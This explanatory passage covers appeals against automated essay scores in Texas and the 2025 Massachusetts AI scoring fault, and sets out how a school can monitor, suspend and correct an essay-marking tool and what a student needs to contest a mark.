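Texas charges $50 for a re-mark if the score stays the same. In 2026, about 51,200 requests did not raise the reading score, so fees could total up to $2.6 million. A district with Dallas's success rate of 34% would pay an average of $33 per request. A large district can spread this cost over thousands of tests, but a family that pays for a single unsuccessful re-mark loses the full $50.

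Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, doubted that parents would risk money on re-marking, since most students come from low-income families. In 2025 the district sent 59 of the school's tests to be re-marked, and 22 scores rose. Seven students went from failing to passing, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English.

Parents can request a re-mark, but district staff have to submit it. Access therefore also depends on whether the district has staff to read essays or analyse scores, and on what it hopes to gain. KSAT reports that the North East district sent no tests for re-marking because it decided that re-marks would not benefit scores or campus ratings, though a student there could still have had a good reason to ask for one.

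Since December 2025, Texas has automatically re-marked essays at no charge when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to a bulletin from the Texas Education Agency (2026). This helps students whose district would not have asked for a re-mark. In Northside, the policy affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. But it doesn't cover a student who is five points short because an essay wrongly got a zero.

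The automatic re-mark also gives a second chance to students just below a level, while students just above it keep their scores. If a re-mark can't lower a score, more students will reach the next level even if their writing is no better than last year's. Texas should be careful about comparing results from before and after the change.

A correction can also come too late. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington's school district requested re-marks in June. In late July, the agency told the district that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of the school ratings. The district planned a separate appeal.

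The agency can also correct scores itself. In 2026 its own review included re-marking thousands of tests by hand, which improved the ratings of 11 districts, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).

A school can make appeals fairer by not charging for them. It can also have a teacher who hasn't seen the original mark read the essay, and postpone any decision that depends on the mark until that teacher has finished.

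### How a teacher uncovered the Massachusetts fault

The 2025 scoring fault in Massachusetts was discovered before the state published its final results. The state sends preliminary scores to districts and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July, the teacher in Lowell told the principal and district leaders about the wrong scores. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches, and said it had resolved the problem by early August.

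*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports about 1,400 faulty scores and an average of one or two affected students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 scores across 145 districts is nearly ten per district, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or count something else.

The teacher found the fault by reading essays, and the contractor's correction then covered students whose teachers hadn't noticed a problem. Nothing in the account suggests that an explanation of the scores helped.

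Lowell's assistant superintendent suggested that human checks on 10% of the essays might not be enough. Massachusetts DESE applies this rate in grades 3 to 8, while in grade 10 a person scores every essay. More double marking would help only if someone promptly investigated large differences between the human and machine scores. The existing checks may have included about 140 of the faulty scores. A rule to investigate every essay that the machine scored zero and a person scored four or more might have exposed the fault before any results reached schools.

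### Monitoring a tool in use

A school that has approved a marking tool should keep checking it, because the supplier can change the tool and teachers can set new kinds of essay. Suppose the history department uses its tool all year, and each month two teachers blind-mark 20 essays chosen at random. A serious error is a mark more than three points too low, and the school's limit is 2% of essays. If the true rate is 2%, the sample will contain two or more serious errors in about 6% of months. If the rate rises to 10%, this will happen in about 61% of months, and the department will have about an 85% chance of seeing it at least once within two months.

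Two serious errors in a month are therefore a reason to hold back new marks and read more essays, but they don't prove that the tool has got worse. The fault in Massachusetts affected 0.19% of essays, so a sample of 20 would have only about a 4% chance of including even one with a fault that rare. The department should also read every essay that gets a zero and make it easy for teachers and students to report marks that look wrong.

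The department also needs a fixed set of perhaps 50 essays with agreed marks, including some that the tool once got badly wrong. It should resubmit the set after every update, and once a month in case the supplier has changed something without notice. It should submit each essay twice, because the tool's marks may vary by chance. The supplier receives these essays and could train the tool on them, so the department should replace some every year.

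Together, the two checks help to locate a problem:

| Gap between tool and teachers in the monthly sample | Marks on the fixed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | Stay the same | The students' writing, the task or the teachers' standards have changed |
| Grows | Change | The tool has changed |
| Stays the same | Change | The tool has changed, but the effect on current essays is small or the sample has missed it |

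For every mark, the school should store the text the tool received, the date, the model version, the prompt and rubric, the tool's mark and the final mark. If an update goes wrong, staff can find every essay the faulty version marked. The date alone may not be enough to identify the version, since two versions of Texas's engine scored the same answers in spring 2024.

**Suspension.** The school already plans to suspend the tool if an essay that answers the question gets a zero. It should decide in advance on other triggers too:

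- The average mark on the fixed set moves by more than half a point, or any single mark moves by more than three, and a second submission confirms the change.
- The supplier changes the model or prompt without notice.
- Further reading after a bad month confirms that serious errors exceed the limit.
- Appeals from one task or year group succeed far more often than others, as in third grade in Texas.

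If a school suspends a marking tool because many appeals succeeded, it should re-mark a random sample of essays before lifting the suspension, because students or teachers may have appealed the marks most likely to be wrong. The department also needs a plan for marking essays by hand in the meantime. Without one, it will be under pressure to keep using a tool it no longer trusts.

**Correction.** When the school finds a fault, it should re-mark every essay that the fault could have affected, whether or not the student complained, and then review the decisions that relied on those marks. If a student missed the advanced course because an essay was given 10 instead of 13, the school should correct the mark and offer the student a place. It should also decide beforehand what to do about marks that were too high. One reasonable policy is to correct the records but let students keep places they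 have already taken up.

The school should send each affected student their old and new marks, a short explanation of what went wrong, and the name of someone who can deal with the consequences. It should also notify students whose marks it checked and left unchanged, since they may have heard about the fault and want to know whether it affected them.

### What a student needs to contest a mark

A student has to be able to argue that the essay deserves a different mark. For that, the student needs:

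- the essay exactly as the system received it;
- the rubric, with examples of work at each level;
- the points for each criterion, and whether a person or a machine gave them;
- any automatic rule that affected the mark;
- the deadline, any fee, and whether the mark can go down;
- a person who has the authority to change the mark, reads the essay and gives reasons that refer to it.

Most of this information is about the essay and the procedure. Information about the model, such as a list of the features it measures, is more useful to an auditor checking whether the tool penalises English learners. A student who learned the weight of every feature in the Texas engine could check the calculation but would still have to argue that the essay's ideas deserved two points instead of one. The rubric and the examples help with that argument.

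Automatic rules are an exception, because a student can check whether they were applied correctly. In spring 2024, Texas automatically gave a zero to essays of fewer than nine words and to essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the passage, the question or the directions. About 15% of third-grade essays received a zero under these two rules. A student who wrote two pages and sees "not enough words" next to a zero can tell that part of the essay went missing before the engine scored it.
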